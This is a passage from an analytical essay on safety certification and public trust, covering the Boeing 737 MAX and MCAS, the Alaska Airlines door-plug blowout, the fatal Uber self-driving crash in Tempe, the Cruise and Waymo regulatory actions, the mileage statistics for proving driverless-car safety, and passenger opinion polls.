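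### Did the wish for public acceptance cause the crashes?

The FAA would probably have approved the MAX in 2017 even if it had been indifferent to public opinion, because its certification engineers still wouldn't have known about the ten-second test or the full extent of the redesign. If simulator training had cost Boeing and its customers nothing, Boeing would have had much less reason to play down MCAS or remove it from the manual, and the FAA and pilots would have been more likely to ask how it could fail.

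This suggests that commercial pressure, concealment and weak oversight explain the original approval much better than a wish to reassure passengers. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Boeing had to persuade the regulator, which would set the training requirement, and the airlines, which wanted to avoid paying for the training. Few passengers probably had an opinion about how Boeing classified its flight software.

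The economic models of approval help to explain why this was so damaging, because in them approval justifies confidence only if the firm can't hide bad results. Boeing could run a test, get an alarming result and say nothing. A certificate based only on the results Boeing chose to disclose couldn't justify much confidence, however sincerely the FAA issued it.

It is more plausible that a wish for public acceptance influenced the FAA after the first crash, when grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting that it had approved a dangerous design. That would help explain why officials so readily called the crash a one-off. However, that motive is hard to separate from genuine confidence in pilots, which Bahrami still expressed to investigators in December 2019. The emails that the inspector general reviewed are some evidence against the motive, at least for the last three days before the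 grounding.

### New rules and missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, with provisions on subjects including the disclosure of safety-critical information, assessments of how an aircraft's systems work together, and the rule for modified versions of older aircraft. These are sensible responses to the problems with MCAS, but the FAA was slow to carry some of them out. The Senate Commerce Committee complained that a policy due within 60 days took effect only in January 2023. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed its 2021 recommendation to update the rule on modified aircraft as open.

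In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to it were empty. The cause appeared to be missing bolts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls securing bolts "about the lowest-hanging fruit of high-reliability engineering". In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, had warned the head of the 737 programme that production pressure was harming quality, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

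This time the FAA acted within hours and grounded 171 aircraft. It also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, and its head, Mike Whitaker, said it was time to re-examine delegation. But delegation of the final check can't have been the problem, because the FAA did that check itself. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate, and the FAA had been issuing those certificates for the MAX since 2019. This aircraft was almost new, so FAA inspectors had certified it with bolts missing. It is not very surprising that they didn't notice, since a cabin panel covers the bolts.

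Later that year the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations for improving the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production. The FAA, like Boeing, had met a written requirement that wasn't demanding enough. It had carried out more audits than its policy required from 2021 to 2023, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), but the inspector general considered the policy inadequate for a company of Boeing's size.

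### Alternate weeks

On 29 September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing's delegated staff issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificates, and it returned full authority to Boeing from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

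This was a reasonable way to look for leniency because both groups were checking the same models from the same factories over the same months. If Boeing's staff had been overlooking problems, they should have recorded fewer than the FAA did.

The comparison is much better at detecting leniency about common faults than about rare ones. Suppose each group checked 200 aircraft. If there were five minor faults per aircraft, the FAA would record about 1,000 and Boeing staff who missed a fifth of them would record about 800, a difference far too large to be chance. If one aircraft in 50 had a serious fault, the FAA would find four and Boeing staff who missed half would find two, which could easily be chance. In its announcement, the FAA gave no counts and didn't say how similar the findings had to be to be called comparable.

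Boeing's staff also knew which weeks they would be inspecting and that the company's authority depended on the result. The auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when they expected checks, and Boeing's staff may have done the same. Unannounced second inspections of aircraft that Boeing had already passed would be a stronger test, because the FAA could see what Boeing's staff had missed. They would also be worth doing now that the alternate weeks have ended.

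None of this would have caught the fault in MCAS. The approved design made MCAS rely on one sensor, so an honest inspector from either organisation would have passed any MAX that Boeing built to that design, in any week. The FAA also approves a design only once, so it has no series of similar decisions to divide between two teams. A second team could repeat some of the safety assessments, but it might share the first one's assumptions about pilots.

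The MAX has since had another design problem that factory checks wouldn't reveal. Its engines have a device that limits vibration after damage, such as from a bird strike. In two incidents in 2023, the device released oil that filled part of the aircraft with smoke, and in one of them the pilot could hardly see past the first officer. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that some pilots may still not know about the device's effects, and that airlines should have a permanent fix installed by mid-2028. Some Airbus aircraft also have a version of the device, so Boeing isn't the only manufacturer that finds it hard to foresee how a new feature will behave.

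### Why certified airliners rarely crash

The best argument that aircraft certification gets a lot right is the safety record. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony given two months after the grounding, reported that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. In the previous ten years, one airline passenger had died in over 90 million flights.

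However, the figures don't show how much of the safety record is due to certification, because pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics also keep aircraft safe. The American figures also exclude both MAX crashes because they happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the design.

Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues that tests and calculations can't explain airliners' safety record. Regulators want a critical system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures, and testing one for that long would take more than 114,000 years. Shorter tests also leave out parts of the real world. Engineers fire dead birds into an engine from a cannon to see whether it can survive hitting birds, but experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

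In practice, Downer says, regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and assume that the new model will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from accidents. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airliners have rounded windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed.

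In terms of Bayes' rule, Downer's claim is that the odds of a new airliner being safe are already very high before the regulator starts work. Certification could then be quite poor at distinguishing safe designs from unsafe ones and still be followed by very few crashes. It would give much less assurance about an aircraft that isn't closely related to any already in service.

Downer's example of such an aircraft is Concorde, which had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than ordinary airliners. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with only one crash, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The argument also doesn't show that testing is useless, and Downer doesn't think it is. Tests may stop many bad designs before they carry passengers, and those designs never appear in the accident statistics.

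Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design errors, not to a flaw that no test could have found. But his account helps explain how the errors got through certification. Half a century of experience with most of the aircraft was a good reason to trust those parts. MCAS had no such record on the 737, but Boeing made it appear to have one by presenting it as an addition to an older system.

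## The Uber crash and permission for driverless cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The FAA had at least reviewed the 737 MAX before certifying it, but no public agency had reviewed the software driving the Volvo. The car was allowed on the road without evidence that it was safe, so the crash is not an example of a certificate failing.

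The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not make them. Uber gave investigators the car's data, which let them reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in detail.

### Six seconds in Tempe

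| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
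| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown |

The sensors picked up Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

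Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. If a crash was still unavoidable within Uber's braking limits after that second, the software would slow the car only gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

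The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product, but a British testing organisation also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it.

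That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber, like Boeing, relied on a person as the backup, and in both cases the backup was weakest when it was needed. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and people pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. If two operators had each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would have been looking away at once only about a ninth of the time.

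The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for allowing that distraction. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the videos, even though the few it checked had shown 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, when she may have been impaired by methamphetamine.

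### What Uber needed to test in Arizona

Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. A 2015 governor's order allowed tests if somebody could direct the car's movement when necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies to submit a written safety statement, but only for cars with nobody inside, and the state had no process for verifying it. Arizona therefore checked even less than the FAA, which had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's staff.

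The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, but it had none for automated driving. The Volvo still met every standard that applied to it after Uber installed its own software and switched off the emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking. A car can therefore be fully compliant even if no outsider has ever reviewed its automated driving system.

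NHTSA instead invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering 12 subjects, such as how the car detects objects and what it does when something fails. The agency said it would not approve these documents, and that one of their purposes was "building public trust, acceptance, and confidence". By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) reports that Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some assessments had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures". Uber published its first self-assessment almost eight months after the crash.

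A self-assessment that any company can write and nobody checks can't have a diagnostic value much above 1. Writing one may still be useful, since a company that has to describe how it supervises its operators might notice that its supervision is lacking. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

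NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve both transparency and safety. The first point is serious, because nobody had an accepted test for how well a car perceives its surroundings, and an official pass based on a bad test might have been worse than none. But no such test is needed to find out whether a company reviews its videos, or what its car does when it can't avoid a crash. The NTSB's overview *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still describes the self-assessments as having "very limited benefit".

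### How Uber got back on the road

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission a week later. The company then commissioned an outside review, set up a separate safety department and put a second operator back in each car. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to remember where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

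Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with a permit from Pennsylvania. The state had published its guidance that July, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced it significantly. Applicants had to describe their training, their measures against inattention and their earlier tests on closed courses. Companies didn't legally need the permit, but all six testing in the state had applied for one. The transportation department said the permit was itself an incentive because it served as a stamp of approval.

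This permit was partly a trust signal, but the state did some checking before granting it. All six companies received one, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. But the state had sent every application back for more information or clarification, which may have made the tests safer. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules like these work, so the size of any effect is unknown. The most obvious protection was Uber's own decision to drive only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

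Uber itself never finished the safety programme that the NTSB had asked for. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, and that the recommendation was closed in April 2024.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Human drivers kill someone so rarely that this distance is almost no evidence of whether the cars were as safe.

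Suppose that a type of car causes *r* deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, one can say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below:

*r* = 3 ÷ *n*

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe. NHTSA's more recent estimates of the human rate are 1.26 for 2023 and 1.20 for 2024, which reduce the distance to about 240 million and 250 million miles. Even without a death, Uber's 560,000 miles in Tempe could only have ruled out rates above about 490 times the 1.09 figure.

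A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. By then the developer would have replaced the software many times, and one version's record doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The table uses the 1.09 figure to show a car's chance of passing a short test and its chance of passing a long one.

| Car's true death rate | No deaths in 1 million miles | No deaths in 275 million miles |
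|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human rate | 90% | almost 0% |
| Twice the human rate | 98% | 0.2% |
| Same as the human rate | 99% | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 99.5% | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 99.9% | 74% |

The short test is nearly worthless, because a car ten times as deadly as a human driver passes it nine times in ten. The long test is very good at stopping dangerous cars, but it also fails 78% of cars that are twice as safe as human drivers. A fairer test would allow some deaths and run for longer. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would typically need to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer than a human driver.

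Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show before release that driverless cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Injuries are easier to measure because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Their calculations use a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive just under 4 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is no higher. A large test programme could cover that distance, but a car could be better than people at avoiding minor injuries and worse at avoiding deaths.

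One objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about a car's safety until it has driven. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues rightly argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so some confidence exists before the first mile. But the researcher added that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on what one could justify beforehand. A million miles without a death multiplies the odds that a car is very safe, as opposed to very dangerous, by only about 1.1. Nearly all the confidence at approval therefore has to come from other sources, such as engineering analysis and simulation, and driverless cars, unlike airliners, can't draw on half a century of similar designs.

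Evidence accumulates much faster after release. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in about 17 months. But the public shares the road with those cars while the data is being collected. A regulator can limit that risk by letting the fleet grow in stages, provided it sees the crash data and can withdraw permission.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

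California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and serving the public. It also made companies report how often their software handed control back to a person. The NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in situations where it should hand over control.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown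 officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

One unusual crash that began with a human driver's mistake is very weak evidence about Cruise's average risk, and the DMV didn't claim otherwise. It acted because of a specific hazard, a car that moved off with a person beneath it, and because it had lost confidence in the company. The second reason may be stronger, because a regulator can't estimate a company's average risk if it can't trust the company's reports.

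### A federal programme to build trust

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary national programme, AV STEP, that went well beyond the self-assessments. A company would submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An independent assessor would examine it, NHTSA would set conditions, and the company would then report regularly and after certain events. The agency would publish much of the information.

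One stated aim of the programme was to give companies a way to "build public trust" by showing a commitment to responsible practices. NHTSA also wrote that acceptance would not be "an assurance of safety", and that existing methods couldn't conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe. These statements are consistent, since one can reasonably trust a company more for opening its records without concluding that its cars are safe. But a passenger who saw that a federal agency had accepted a car into a safety programme would quite likely miss the distinction, as many people do with FDA approval.

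Passengers never had the chance, because NHTSA withdrew the proposal. It did so on 26 June 2026, mainly because it expected few companies to join, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Others had objected to the plan for independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

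Companies whose cars meet the existing standards can already put them on the road without NHTSA's approval, so for them the programme offered little except a trust signal. If their comments were sincere, they didn't think the signal was worth the paperwork, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate the burden. Either way, a voluntary scheme that demands real evidence has to offer applicants something they can't get without it.

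Cars that don't meet the standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel or pedals, still need an exemption. A 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists four possible legal grounds, one of which is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Zoox, whose robotaxi has an unusual design, received an exemption on 30 July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles over two years, under enhanced oversight. If each one drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 250 million miles by the time the exemption ran out, just about enough for NHTSA to compare its death rate with the 2024 rate for human drivers.

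### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the best evidence of safety of any driverless service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison and has a lot to gain from the result, but injury crashes are common enough over that distance that chance can't explain a gap this large. The evidence on deaths is much more limited, because average human drivers would cause only about three over the same distance.

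On 11 November 2026 the California DMV nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another had appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and in June Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem.

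The two findings don't conflict. Waymo says the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes, however many miles it covered. A good average can also include a bad result on one type of road. Suppose 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, where its cars had the same injury crash rate as human drivers, and its rate was 82% lower than theirs everywhere else. If human drivers had the same rate on both types of road, the overall reduction would still be about 78%.

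The DMV based its decision on the specific hazard, and it had good reason to. The failure had come back after an attempted fix, and the construction workers it endangered hadn't chosen to ride in a driverless car. But if Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers on freeways, some passengers will now make the same trips at greater risk with human drivers. Nobody can tell how much greater the risk is without separate crash figures for freeways.

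Public confidence may have affected the timing. A clip of the car at the police traffic break had gone viral, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But the DMV cited recurring incidents going back to May. If it had mainly wanted to calm the public, it could have suspended the whole service, as it had with Cruise.

Waymo went further than the order required and stopped using freeways across the country. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The nationwide pause may have been good public relations, but it was also sensible engineering if the same software drives the cars in Phoenix and Miami. The cars kept running on city streets, where the DMV had found no comparable hazard.

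## Opinion surveys after the crashes and about AI

If certificates guided people well, trust in a product would rise and fall with its safety. Polls about the 737 MAX and driverless cars allow a rough check of this, because investigators later learned much about the risks of both.

### What travellers said about the MAX

In spring 2019, while the MAX was grounded, several firms asked people whether they would fly on it again. Atmosphere Research, a travel consultancy, surveyed 2,000 American airline passengers online between 27 April and 1 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many fliers say they will avoid Boeing’s 737 Max*. The bank UBS surveyed 1,000 US residents (AVweb, *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX*, 2019). Barclays, also a bank, surveyed about 1,760 people in Europe and North America who flew at least once a year. *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying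 the MAX* (Creedy, 2019) gives the breakdown.

| Survey | Willing to fly | Reluctant to fly |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere Research | 14% definitely would within six months of its return | At least 20% definitely would not in that time |
| UBS | – | 70% would hesitate to book; 8% would never fly on it |
| Barclays | 19% would be comfortable immediately | 23% would wait a year or more; 21% would never be comfortable |

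The gap between 8% and 21% may be mostly due to how the questions were worded. UBS counted people who said no amount of safe flying would settle their worries. Barclays asked about comfort, and many people fly despite feeling uncomfortable. Barclays also refused to show Reuters its questionnaire or explain its method (Kahn and Rucinski, 2019, *Fears of flying Boeing's 737 MAX won't get in way*).

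UBS thought even 8% was too high as a forecast, and cut it to about 3% after allowing for people's booking habits. The arithmetic seems to be that 70% of people had concerns, 12% of those said safe operation wouldn't resolve them (8% of everyone), and only a third of people regularly check which aircraft they will be on (3%). This assumes that people who have decided to avoid the MAX check no more often than anyone else, which is hard to believe. The true figure was probably between 3% and 8%.

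In May 2019, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,008 American adults what mattered when they bought a plane ticket. Price came first for 57%, and the aircraft's maker or model for 3%. Only 43% could name the MAX as the aircraft in the crashes.

A second Reuters/Ipsos poll covered 1,005 adults on 8 and 9 December 2020, three weeks after the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly. By then only 39% said they were very or somewhat familiar with the crashes. *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2020) reports that 57% said they were unlikely to fly on the aircraft after hearing about its safety problems.

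The questionnaire in Ipsos (2020) shows how much the 57% figure depends on the questions that came before it. It lists a question about confidence in the MAX before any mention of the crashes, to which 31% answered that they had at least a little confidence, 25% that they had little or none, and 44% that they weren't sure. After the questions about the crashes, it asked how likely people would be to fly on a MAX "right now", and only 17% were unsure. A good part of the 57% must be people who formed an opinion of the aircraft only after they were asked about the crashes.

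Ipsos asked about flying on the MAX "right now" during the pandemic, when demand for flights was around 30% of its 2019 level. Many respondents would have been unlikely to board any aircraft that week, and 44% had never flown for personal reasons even before the pandemic. Ipsos didn't ask the same question about an Airbus, so there is no way to tell how much of the reluctance was about the MAX. When Ipsos asked about flying on the MAX once it had been back in service for six months, the share who said they were unlikely to do so fell to 45%. Respondents may have expected to trust the aircraft more by then, or may just have hoped that the pandemic would be over.

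### What travellers did

American Airlines began flying the MAX again on 29 December 2020, between Miami and New York. It told passengers which aircraft they would be on and let them switch for free. Skift (2021) reports that 13 of the airline's 14 MAX flights in the first week were more than 90% full, compared with an airline average of 65% over the first nine months of 2020. That was a holiday week, and officials and aviation enthusiasts took some of the seats on the first day. Brazil's Gol, which had brought the aircraft back three weeks earlier, filled 81% of its seats that December, one percentage point less than a year before. Calder (2021) notes in *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings* that this figure also covers Gol's other 737s, and that people who fly during a pandemic may be unusually tolerant of risk.

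In *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, a master's thesis at MIT, Zhang (2020) ran a more careful test before the MAX returned to service, using the seat maps on airlines' websites. American then planned to start using the MAX on 18 August 2020 for five of its twelve daily flights from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport. In March, Zhang counted the seats already taken on flights in the two weeks before that date and the two weeks after. The five flights averaged 29.6 taken seats before the planned switch and 29.0 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

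Two in five passengers told Atmosphere Research that they would accept a more expensive or less convenient flight to avoid the MAX. If they had done so, those MAX flights would each have had about 12 fewer seats taken, which clearly didn't happen. A small boycott is harder to rule out. After adjusting for price, day and departure time, Zhang estimated that a MAX flight had 1.7 fewer seats taken, or about 6%, with a p-value of 0.08. An Air Canada route showed no sign of avoidance, but the pandemic had emptied most of its flights by the time Zhang collected the data. People who book a summer flight in March may also not be typical, and seat maps don't show passengers who haven't chosen a seat.

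Zhang's supervisor, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, had already predicted that MAX flights would be full. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), Barnett pointed to United Airlines, which had a passenger dragged off a flight in 2017. Among people who knew of the incident, 79% told pollsters they would choose American over United, and 44% said they would pay 30% more and make a stop to avoid United. The actual boycott was too small to detect. Passengers also returned to the DC-10 within six months of a 1979 crash in Chicago that led regulators to ground it.

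Barnett also acknowledged that fear can keep people off aircraft. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine explosion killed one passenger in 2018, and American air traffic was still 9% lower a year after the attacks of September 2001. Barnett thought the MAX was different because experts all over the world were examining it before it flew again, whereas after the attacks people could reasonably think that another might come at any time.

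Full flights are weaker evidence of trust than they look, though. Airlines' pricing software cuts the fare on a flight that sells badly, so a plane can fill up even if some people avoid it. Passengers who don't know they are on a MAX also haven't decided to trust the FAA's approval of it, and most didn't know, according to *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021). Southwest said in 2019 that well under 1% of its customers traditionally checked the aircraft type. In surveys, a third to two-thirds of travellers say they check, but apparently mostly to see how cramped the plane will be.

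A few travellers do check the aircraft model when they book. The travel site Kayak added a filter for excluding the MAX in March 2019. Good Morning America reported that use of the filter levelled off as the news faded, then jumped to 15 times the usual level in the days after the door plug blew out in January 2024. Even then, very few people may have used it. If one search in 2,000 normally used the filter, the jump would have raised that share to less than 1%.

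### Whether the distrust was a mistake

Public confidence in the MAX appears to have run opposite to the risk. Passengers boarded it freely in 2017 and 2018, when it still had the fault in MCAS. They said they were afraid of it in 2019, when it wasn't flying, and in December 2020, after Boeing had repaired the fault. None of these polls dates from before the crashes, so the only evidence of the earlier confidence is that people boarded.

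But sensible people can base their trust only on what they know. Before the crashes, almost no passenger could have known about MCAS. Afterwards, passengers had learned something about the FAA as well as the aircraft, and the same agency certified the repaired MAX.

The strict and lenient certifiers from the first section show how much this could matter. Among the products that the strict one certified, 2.6% were unsafe, compared with 11.6% for the lenient one. Suppose a passenger is 90% sure that the FAA is strict, and then one of its certified designs proves unsafe. That is about 4.5 times as likely with a lenient certifier, so the passenger should now be only about 66% sure. Their estimate of the chance that the next certified design is unsafe should rise from 3.5% to 5.6%, so trust can fall without any panic or misunderstanding.

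If people reasoned like this, they should have become warier of the FAA and of everything it certifies, not just the MAX. Some survey answers are consistent with this. In the Atmosphere Research survey, 56% of business travellers and 44% of leisure travellers thought that Boeing and the FAA were too cosy, according to The Points Guy's *Study* (2019). Their view had some basis, given how much of the certification the FAA had handed to Boeing's own staff. In December 2020, 31% of adults had little or no confidence that the FAA puts safety first when it decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly, while 53% had at least a little. Without answers to the same question from 2017, however, these figures cannot show that confidence fell.

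After the door-plug accident, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 1,152 adults between 25 and 29 January 2024. The Associated Press' *AP-NORC Poll* (2024) reports that about seven in ten still called air travel safe. But only two in ten had a great deal of confidence that aircraft were free of structural faults. About a quarter had that much confidence that government agencies had made the necessary safety rules, and 45% had that much confidence in pilots' training. These answers were fairly discerning, since flying was very safe and the pilots had done well, but the manufacturer and the regulator had not.

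After an army helicopter and a passenger plane collided near Washington, 64% of people thought air travel was safe, down from 71% a year earlier, according to Mahoning Matters' *Has trust in US air travel fallen since the DC crash?* (2025). AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* reports that people had the most confidence in pilots and the least in federal agencies.

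So lower trust in the certifier was reasonable. Refusing to fly on the repaired MAX is harder to defend, because by then it had received far more scrutiny than most aircraft, including from regulators in Europe and Brazil who could make their own assessment. Waiting six months, as some respondents preferred, wouldn't have told them much, because on the FAA's estimate of the risk, even the unrepaired aircraft would probably have flown for that long without a crash.

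The polls can't show how many people reasoned well, because pollsters mostly didn't ask for reasons. They also can't show how the FAA's approval on 18 November 2020 affected confidence. Measuring that would have required asking the same question just before and just after the approval, ideally with a second group of respondents who hadn't heard the news.

### Fear of driverless cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles for years, including shortly before and after the Tempe crash. The figures below come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019), Teslarati (2024) and InsideEVs.

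| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after Tempe | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA surveyed 1,014 drivers between 5 and 8 April 2018, less than three weeks after the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, with a margin of error of 4 points, according to The Detroit Bureau. The ten-point rise in fear of self-driving cars is therefore unlikely to be chance. The rise was larger among millennials, from 49% to 64% (Insurance Journal, 2018). It can't be attributed to the Tempe crash alone, because a Tesla driver also died in California that March. Fear was still lower after the crash than in early 2017.

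Other polls showed a smaller change. In autumn 2017, 25% of Americans told Northeastern University and Gallup that they were likely to ride in a self-driving car, and 27% gave a similar answer to Reuters and Ipsos in January 2018. After the crash, Brookings found 21%. These polls used different methods, so a drop of a few points may not reflect a change in opinion.

It was certainly reasonable to fear Uber's cars more after the crash. At the human death rate, Uber's 560,000 miles on the Tempe route would have had about a 1 in 160 chance of including a death. Picking out that route after the crash exaggerates the evidence, but even over five times the distance the chance would have been only about 1 in 33. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, though, and one death was much weaker evidence about those, since other companies had different software and might have supervised their operators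 better.

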